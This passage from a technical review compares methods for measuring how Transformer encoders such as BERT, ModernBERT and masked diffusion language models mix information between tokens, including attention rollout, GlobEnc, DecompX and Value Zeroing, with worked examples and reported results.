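$$\mathrm{LOR} = \ln \frac{p/(1-p)}{q/(1-q)} .$$

A rise from 1% to 50% gives a score of 4.6. Kim and colleagues calculated this score for all pairs of tokens in 10,000 sentences, using BERT-large, RoBERTa-large and DistilBERT. The test uses the prediction task the models learned in training, so it doesn't need an additional classifier, as an ordinary probe does.

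The models usually could not recover the exact words. The correct token was among the top ten predictions 22.1% of the time for BERT, 7.9% for RoBERTa and 8.2% for DistilBERT. Kim and colleagues suggest that the representations hold information about their neighbours that is more abstract than the neighbours' identities.

The kind of pair made a clear difference:

- In BERT and RoBERTa, pieces of the same word revealed most about each other, followed by words with a direct grammatical link. In DistilBERT, a head revealed more about its dependent than pieces of a word did about each other.
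- More distant grammatical relations helped in BERT, but not in RoBERTa or DistilBERT.
- Auxiliary verbs and their main verbs were highly recoverable from each other in all three models. Words that introduce a clause, such as "that", had the weakest links with their verbs among the function words tested.
- In BERT, function words revealed more about the content words they belong to than the other way round. RoBERTa showed no consistent difference, and DistilBERT mostly showed the reverse.
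- Scores fell with distance in all three models, most sharply between one and two tokens.

The ordering for BERT fits the early layers in the feed-forward study, where pieces of one word dominated the amplified pairs. But the comparison is less straightforward because recovery was often just as good when Kim and colleagues repeated the test with only the revealed token's input vectors, which contain its identity and position but nothing about the sentence. In BERT, the stored representations helped slightly with pieces of a word and some grammatical relations. In RoBERTa and DistilBERT, they generally made no difference or made the predictions worse.

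The pairs that lost most from the stored representations included common combinations such as "United" and "States", and "Grand" and "Prix". A model can guess "States" from "United" without any information from the original sentence, so high recoverability between the parts of a name is not evidence that a component has mixed one part into the other. The model still uses all its layers to carry "United" to the masked position and make the prediction, so the result does not show that the layers are unnecessary.

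In BERT, 52 of the 100 pairs that gained most from the stored representations involved an apostrophe, as in "wasn't". The letter "t" is highly ambiguous alone, but its representation in context can indicate that it belongs to a contraction. This suggests that pairs in which neither word reveals the other are a more promising place to look for contextual mixing.

### Why the methods disagree

A common reason for a source to have a long contribution but a small removal effect is that other sources carry the same information. In the biography of Ron Masak, masking "actor" leaves "Ron" and "He", which carry some of the same information. Layer normalization can also compensate for a missing source, and later layers can compensate for changes in earlier ones. The small effect therefore shows that the source is replaceable, not that the model doesn't use it. Removing the redundant sources together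 is a better test. If the joint effect is much larger than the sum of the separate effects, the sources can substitute for one another.

Later layers can compensate for the intervention under perturbed masking, but not under Value Zeroing measured at the end of the same layer. If a pair of words shows a large effect under Value Zeroing in one layer but a small one under perturbed masking, other words or later layers have probably compensated. The opposite pattern suggests that the influence passes through another layer or through the attention weights.

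Interventions on attention weights can give very different results from interventions on values. For one head, let source $b$ have weight $\alpha$ and transformed vector $t_b$, and let $\bar{t}$ be the weighted average of the other sources' transformed vectors. Setting the value of $b$ to zero changes the head's output by $-\alpha t_b$. Blocking attention to $b$ rescales the other weights to sum to one, so the output changes by $\alpha(\bar{t} - t_b)$.

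Suppose [SEP] has a weight of 0.9 and the vector $(0.1, 0)$, and the other tokens' vectors average $(0, 2)$. Value Zeroing then changes the output by only 0.09, while blocking changes it by 1.80. Blocking has a larger effect because it also removes the large weight on [SEP], which leaves little weight for the other tokens. A token with a low Value Zeroing score can therefore still influence the layer.

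*Beyond the Sink Interpretation* (2026) compares the two interventions in a model that controls a robot, applying them to the token that marks the beginning of the input, which attracts a lot of attention. From all 15 starting states, blocking attention to this token changed the robot's final action less than Value Zeroing did. Immediately after the attention heads, however, blocking caused the larger change on average. This average leaves out about half of the cases in layer 1, where the token gets the most attention, and the model is very different from BERT. Even so, we can't infer the size of an effect in one component from its size at the end of the model, so a claim about a component needs a measurement at that component.

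An intervention can also produce inputs of a kind that never occurred in training. BERT was trained on text in which about 12% of the tokens were [MASK]. In the reconstruction test, 19 tokens out of 20 may be masked, and the model receives stored vectors computed from the unmasked sentence. In the first version of their paper, from December 2022, Kim and colleagues wrote that this mismatch with training was the more likely explanation for the poor results with stored representations. In the published version, they treat it as one possibility and suggest masking only the token to be predicted. Until someone tries this, a low score in the reconstruction test is weak evidence that information is absent. Perturbed masking is closer to training, since two masked tokens are normal for BERT in a 20-token sentence, though they are a high proportion of a six-word one.

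A value vector of zero is unusual as well. It removes the source's share of the value bias along with the part that depends on the token, so even a source that contributes only the bias would get a score above zero. We could instead set the value to the bias $b_V^h$, or to the average value over many texts, and check whether the ranking stays the same. If it changes, the score depends on the value we use to represent an absent token.

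Finally, a few large elements can dominate the distance between two vectors. If a vector has one element of 10 and 767 elements of 0.1, and removing a source reverses the sign of 384 of the small elements, the cosine distance is only 0.07, even though half of the elements changed. Without the large element, it would be 1.00. Euclidean distance, as in perturbed masking, has the related problem that a moderate change in one large element can outweigh changes in hundreds of small ones.

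This matters most in layers 10 and 11 of BERT-base, where seven dimensions accounted for most of the feed-forward network's measured effect. If two methods disagree there, we should recalculate both scores without those dimensions, or after dividing each dimension by its standard deviation over many texts. If the disagreement disappears, it came from the choice of distance and isn't evidence of how the model treats the two words.

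## Combining layers and moving to newer models

From the second layer on, the vector at each position mixes information from several words. Part of what position 2 passes to [MASK] in the 12th layer may come from "capital", and part of what counts as [MASK]'s own contribution may have come from "Tokyo" in an earlier layer. To measure how much "Tokyo" shaped the final representation, we have to combine the maps of all the layers.

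Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, showed that a late layer's attention weights reveal little about the input words. They trained a six-layer encoder to predict whether a missing verb should be singular or plural. They measured each word's importance by replacing the word with an unknown-word symbol and recording how much the probability of the correct answer changed. The attention weights from [CLS] had a rank correlation with these scores of 0.69 in the first layer, between −0.11 and 0.10 in layers 2 to 4, and 0.29 in the last layer.

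### Attention rollout

Their main remedy, attention rollout, multiplies the maps of successive layers. For each layer $\ell$, it averages the attention weights over heads to get a matrix $W_\ell$, then gives the residual connection half of the total:

$$\hat{A}_\ell = \tfrac{1}{2} W_\ell + \tfrac{1}{2} I , \qquad R = \hat{A}_L \hat{A}_{L-1} \cdots \hat{A}_1 .$$

Here is an invented case with two layers and two tokens, "Tokyo" first and [MASK] second. Rows are targets and columns are sources.

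$$\hat{A}_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.9 & 0.1 \\ 0.3 & 0.7 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \hat{A}_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.8 & 0.2 \\ 0.1 & 0.9 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \hat{A}_2 \hat{A}_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.78 & 0.22 \\ 0.36 & 0.64 \end{pmatrix} .$$

The second layer's map gives "Tokyo" a share of only 0.1 at [MASK], while rollout gives it 0.36 because it adds two paths from the word to the final vector. One path goes through the position of "Tokyo" between the two layers and contributes $0.1 \times 0.9 = 0.09$. The other goes through the position of [MASK], which had already taken up some of "Tokyo" in the first layer, and contributes $0.9 \times 0.3 = 0.27$.

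Abnar and Zuidema also proposed attention flow, which treats each share as the capacity of a pipe and computes the largest flow from the final vector to each input word. A path can carry only as much as its narrowest pipe, so "Tokyo" gets $0.1 + 0.3 = 0.4$. In the verb task, both methods did much better than raw weights, with correlations of 0.71 for rollout and 0.70 for flow in the last layer. In a DistilBERT model fine-tuned on film reviews, where they compared the scores with gradients, the correlations were only 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow, compared with 0.09 for raw weights.

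Removing one word at a time is an imperfect standard when another word carries the same information, as "great" and "amusing" do in an example from the DecompX paper by Modarressi and colleagues.

Rollout also tends to make all the targets look alike. In *Interior interpretability with attention rollout*, Biccari, Huang and Zuazua (2026) apply a standard result about products of matrices whose rows sum to one. For each pair of rows in a matrix, they add up the absolute differences between entries and halve the total, then take the largest result. When this number is small, every row is close to the average row. The number for the product of the layers' matrices can never exceed the layers' numbers multiplied together. In the example, it is 0.6 for the first layer, 0.7 for the second and 0.42 for the product. This limit alone does not guarantee that the number shrinks with depth, but it did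 shrink in the Transformers they trained to predict people's age from metabolic measurements.

The fixed half for the residual connection matters a great deal for comparing word pairs, because it removes more of the difference between targets' rows. Suppose every target keeps half of its row for itself and takes the other half from a mixture shared by all targets. After 12 layers, only $0.5^{12}$, or 0.02%, of a row still depends on which target it belongs to. If each target instead takes 18.8% from the mixture, which was the context-mixing ratio of BERT-base, about 8% of the row still depends on the target. The loss is less severe for real targets because they draw on different mixtures.

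### Replacing weights with lengths

GlobEnc, which Modarressi and colleagues introduced in 2022, still multiplies the layers' maps together but builds each map from the lengths of contribution vectors. The maps cover the attention heads, both residual connections and both layer normalizations. The feed-forward network affects them only through the standard deviation in the second normalization, so it cannot change the sources' relative contributions.

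The evaluation against gradient-based scores, described earlier, also covered simpler maps. These are the average rank correlations, with GlobEnc's for comparison:

| Maps combined by rollout | Film reviews (SST-2) | Sentence pairs (MNLI) | Hate speech (HateXplain) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attention weights, residual fixed at half | −0.24 | −0.05 | 0.13 |
| Attention weights, measured residual | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.53 |
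| Lengths, heads only | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| Lengths, residual fixed at half | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| GlobEnc | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.72 |

Using lengths instead of weights helps, as does using the measured strength of the residual connection instead of assuming a half, and so does combining layers. On film reviews, the map of the 12th layer alone scored 0.41. The combined scores stopped improving after the first few layers, which Modarressi and colleagues take to mean that BERT identifies the decisive words early and later only slightly adjusts their ranking.

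### Carrying the vectors through

Multiplying lengths ignores that the next layer may scale some directions more than others. Suppose the vector at "capital" after the first layer is $(3, 1)$, with $(3, 0)$ from "capital" and $(0, 1)$ from "Tokyo". In the second layer, a head passes this vector to [MASK] through a matrix that sets the first element to zero. Everything that arrives comes from "Tokyo", but multiplying normalized lengths credits "Tokyo" with a quarter of it. Multiplying lengths also misses cancellation. If "Tokyo" reaches [MASK] by two paths with opposite vectors, its true contribution is zero, but rollout adds the multiplied lengths of the two paths.

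ALTI uses distances, which have a different problem. As *Contribution Weights* (2026) points out, distances do not split the output into parts, so there is no principled way to turn them into shares of a meaningful total.

DecompX avoids both problems by carrying the vectors themselves. Let $x^{\ell}_{i \Leftarrow k}$ be the part of token $i$'s representation, as it enters layer $\ell$, that comes from the input word at position $k$. Leaving out biases, the heads turn these parts into

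$$a^{\ell}_{i \Leftarrow k} = \sum_{h=1}^{H} \sum_{j=1}^{n} \alpha_{i,j}^h \, x^{\ell}_{j \Leftarrow k} W_V^h W_O^h .$$

The sum over $j$ adds up the contributions from word $k$ that arrive through all positions. The first residual connection adds $x^{\ell}_{i \Leftarrow k}$, because the target's vector is now also a mixture. The normalizations and the feed-forward network split the same way as within one layer, and the resulting parts become the inputs to the next layer. The method reduces vectors to numbers only at the end.

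The procedure can continue through the classifier on top of BERT, which gives every word a positive or negative share of the score for each class. Modarressi and colleagues evaluated it with the masking test described earlier. These are the average drops in the probability of the original prediction, where larger is better:

| Method | SST-2 | MNLI | Question answering (QNLI) | HateXplain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
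| GlobEnc | 0.307 | 0.498 | 0.342 | 0.401 |
| GlobEnc with the feed-forward network | 0.326 | 0.533 | 0.354 | 0.406 |
| ALTI | 0.416 | 0.515 | 0.355 | 0.469 |
| Integrated gradients for the whole model | 0.340 | 0.579 | 0.381 | 0.445 |
| DecompX | 0.627 | 0.703 | 0.453 | 0.612 |
| DecompX without the feed-forward network | 0.494 | 0.601 | 0.452 | 0.546 |
| DecompX without the classifier | 0.288 | 0.591 | 0.380 | 0.435 |

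The complete method performed best by a wide margin. It also did best on inputs reduced to their most important words. With 10% of the tokens left, its accuracy on film reviews fell by 2.64 percentage points from 92.89%, compared with a fall of 7.34 points for the next best vector-based method.

However, much of DecompX's advantage comes from the classifier rather than from carrying vectors. Without the classifier, DecompX scores words by the length of their final vectors at [CLS], so the closest comparison is with GlobEnc including the feed-forward network. In that comparison, DecompX is ahead by 0.03 to 0.06 on three datasets and behind by 0.04 on film reviews. Modarressi and colleagues conclude that carrying vectors has a clear benefit, but the benefit seems modest in these results and depends on the task. Scoring by final length still ignores direction, whereas the classifier picks out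 the directions that matter for the decision.

For "Tokyo" and [MASK], we could do the same with BERT's word-prediction head and compute the share of "Tokyo" in the score for "Japan". We could also use the parts $x^{\ell}_{i \Leftarrow k}$ to study a single component. If we measured the contribution of the word "Tokyo" at [MASK] just before and after the 12th feed-forward network, we would see whether that network amplifies the word itself, and not only the mixed vector at its position.

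### What changes in ModernBERT

*Smarter, Better, Faster, Longer* (Warner, Chaffin and colleagues, 2024) introduced ModernBERT, a masked language model with 22 layers in its base version and 28 in its large one. Trained on 2 trillion tokens, it accepts texts of up to 8,192 tokens, compared with BERT's 512. Four of its differences from BERT affect the decompositions.

Normalization comes first, as in the Pre-LN models described earlier:

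$$h_i = x_i + \sum_{h=1}^{H} \sum_{j=1}^{n} \alpha_{i,j}^h \, \mathrm{LN}_1(x_j) W_V^h W_O^h , \qquad y_i = h_i + \mathrm{FF}\bigl(\mathrm{LN}_2(h_i)\bigr) .$$

Within one layer, the first normalization no longer needs splitting, because it acts on each source's vector before any mixing. The model's first layer omits this normalization because the input vectors have already been normalized. The second normalization still needs splitting, with the standard deviation of $h_i$ held fixed. The derivation for Llama and Qwen in *Order-Level Attention Similarity Across Language Models* is a useful template for the attention half, but ModernBERT uses standard layer normalization, so we must still subtract the mean.

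The order of normalization also changes what "before the feed-forward network" means. In BERT, the same vector $z_i$ enters the network and the residual connection. In ModernBERT, the network receives a normalized vector while the residual connection carries the original, so researchers comparing the models have to state which vector they use. If ModernBERT's network produces a few extreme elements, they join the residual sum without being normalized and could dominate the vector lengths for many layers. Measuring contributions after applying the next component's normalization would be safer.

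Only every third layer lets all tokens attend to one another. The others use a sliding window of 128 tokens, so the direct contribution between distant words is exactly zero in those layers. In a long text, most cells of a sliding-window layer's contribution map are therefore zero, and a rank correlation between two such maps would mostly compare ties. We should restrict comparisons to pairs inside the window, or use texts that fit into it. A distant word can still influence the target through vectors that an earlier global layer mixed, which is another reason to track contributions across layers.

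ModernBERT has no biases in its normalizations or linear layers, except in the final layer that predicts words. This removes the need to choose how to treat the bias, a choice that could reverse the sign of a token's share in BERT. It also means that the tokens' contributions can add up to the whole representation.

### Splitting a gated feed-forward network

The fourth difference is the feed-forward network, which in ModernBERT is gated. Each hidden unit computes two sums from the input and multiplies one by the activation of the other. *Clinical ModernBERT* (2025) writes the formula with biases. Without them, and with the output matrix added, it is

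$$\mathrm{FF}(z) = \bigl( g(z W_1) \odot z V_1 \bigr) W_2 ,$$

where $g$ is GELU. The rule for BERT multiplies every source's input to a unit by $g(S)/S$. It assumes that the output depends on a single sum $S$, so it doesn't apply here.

We can derive the integrated-gradients shares in the same way as before. Let source $j$ supply $u_j$ to the first sum and $v_j$ to the second, with totals $S$ and $T$. The unit's output is $g(S)\,T$. On the straight line from zero, the sums at point $t$ are $tS$ and $tT$. The source's share is what it earns through both sums:

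$$\mathrm{IG}_j = \int_0^1 \bigl[ u_j \, g'(tS) \, tT + v_j \, g(tS) \bigr] dt .$$

Integrating the first term by parts gives

$$\mathrm{IG}_j = u_j \, \frac{T \, \bigl(g(S) - M\bigr)}{S} + v_j M , \qquad M = \int_0^1 g(tS)\, dt .$$

$M$ is the average value of the activation on the way from 0 to $S$. For GELU it has an exact form, where $\varphi$ is the density of the standard normal:

$$M = \frac{(S^2 - 1)\,\Phi(S) + S\,\varphi(S) + \tfrac{1}{2}}{2S} .$$

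Adding the shares over all sources gives $T\,(g(S) - M) + T M = g(S)\,T$, the unit's whole output. If $S$ is zero, $M$ is zero and the factor on $u_j$ is $T/4$. With ReLU and a positive $S$, $M$ is $S/2$, so the share is $\tfrac{1}{2}(u_j T + v_j S)$.

For a given target, the factors on $u_j$ and $v_j$ are the same for every source, so all sources still go through one linear map, as in BERT. The computation requires one more matrix multiplication and no numerical integration.

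A simpler rule would hold the gate $g(S)$ at its actual value and give each source $v_j\, g(S)$. These shares also add up to the output, but they ignore what a source does to the gate. Suppose source A supplies 3 to the first sum and 1 to the second, and source B supplies −1 and 3:

| | First sum | Second sum | Integrated gradients | Gate held fixed | Change if we remove the source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
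| Source A | 3 | 1 | 7.30 | 1.95 | 8.29 |
| Source B | −1 | 3 | 0.52 | 5.86 | 4.82 |
| Total | 2 | 4 | 7.82 | 7.82 | |

The two rules rank the sources in opposite orders. Here integrated gradients, like removal, rank A as more important because A opens the gate.

Integrated gradients have their own drawback when the gate is closed. Suppose A supplies only −3 to the first sum and B only 5 to the second. GELU is almost zero at −3, so the output is just −0.02. But GELU dips to about −0.17 between 0 and −3, and the integral includes that dip, so A's share is 0.39 and B's is −0.41. In BERT, a unit whose total is −3 contributes almost nothing to any source's vector, whereas here a unit whose output is almost zero can add noticeable amounts to two sources' vectors. A finding on ModernBERT should therefore hold under both rules or come with an intervention that supports one of them.

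### Masked diffusion language models

Unlike BERT, masked diffusion language models train on texts with anywhere from a few to nearly all tokens masked, and fill in the masks over many steps. Research on their components has grown quickly in 2026, but it addresses different questions from ours.

Kong, Lee and Jo (2026), in *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models*, studied Dream and DiffuLLaMA, two 7-billion-parameter models that other groups had made by further training the left-to-right models Qwen2.5 and LLaMA-2. They scored the connections between components, such as from an attention head to a later feed-forward network. Each score estimates how much the connection affects the difference between the model's answers to a prompt and to an altered version of it. For each model and task, they kept the 1,000 highest-scoring connections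 and calculated the average layer in which the scores were concentrated.

For arithmetic puzzles where every step must work toward a final target, this average moved from layer 16.5 in Qwen to layer 4.8 in Dream. For filling in a missing passage, it moved from 13.7 to 3.8. It did not move earlier in a task where the model must identify which of two named people received something (17.5 in Qwen and 20.4 in Dream). The second pair of models showed the same pattern. In the names task, removing the connections that both models shared reduced accuracy to 28.1%, while removing the same number of other connections left it at 92.4%.

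Training further on the diffusion task also made components less specialized. In the names task, a measure of how selectively the important components favour names fell from 0.90 in Qwen to 0.31 in Dream. The measure reflects which words a component's output points towards, not how strongly the component links one name to another. The comparisons cover only prompts that both models answered correctly, which were about a fifth of the arithmetic puzzles. Kong and colleagues also note that the training data and the objective changed together.

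Catruna and Radoi (2026), in *Induction in Both Directions*, come closer to measuring pairs of tokens. They trained small diffusion models with attention heads but no feed-forward networks, and tested them on sequences of 256 random tokens repeated once. To fill in a mask, a model has to find the matching place in the other copy. Some heads in the first layer bring the mask information about its left and right neighbours. Heads in the second layer use this information to find the answer token, and put 0.25 to 0.70 of their attention weight on it, compared with about 0.03 for the next-highest head.

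To test these roles, they replaced a head's output with its average over unrelated prompts. In the two-layer models, repetition normally raised the log probability of the correct token by about 3.5 to 3.9. Replacing the main left-neighbour head reduced this gain by 2.1 to 2.5, and replacing the main right-neighbour head reduced it by 1.6 to 2.1.

The neighbours matter in this result because they direct attention to the right place. Rollout, GlobEnc and DecompX all take the attention weights as given, so they would assign importance to the token that the second layer copies but none to the neighbours for their role in locating it. The same could happen in BERT if one part of a name helps a head find another mention of the person.

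Catruna and Radoi also found that their models track how much of the text is masked. Masking extra tokens far from a position raised the entropy of the prediction there by 0.29 to 0.45 nats, even though the nearby visible words stayed the same. Perturbed masking on such a model would therefore measure both the loss of the source word and the higher proportion of masks. Masking an unrelated word in the comparison run would keep the proportion equal.

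Several other papers map attention weights. *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Language Models* (2025) reports that some tokens in two 8-billion-parameter models attract far more weight than average, and that which tokens do so changes from one generation step to the next. *Revealing the Attention Floating Mechanism in Masked Diffusion Models* (2026) describes similar shifts between layers. According to *Sink-Aware Pruning for Diffusion Language Models* (2026), Rulli and colleagues found that masking the strongest of these tokens harms the output only slightly. This would be consistent with the tokens having short value vectors, as [SEP] does in BERT, but attention weights alone cannot confirm it. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) defines the value vector of each token in diffusion language models, which is needed first to compute a norm-based score.

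None of these studies measures how a component changes one token's contribution to another in ordinary text. No such measurement on ModernBERT or a similar encoder seems to have appeared by October 2026, although the architecture allows it. Dream and DiffuLLaMA inherit pre-normalization and gated feed-forward networks from their parent models, so the derivation above applies once we replace GELU with their activation function and compute $M$ numerically. We would need to repeat the measurement at several generation steps, because the visible words and the proportion of masks change as the model fills in the text.
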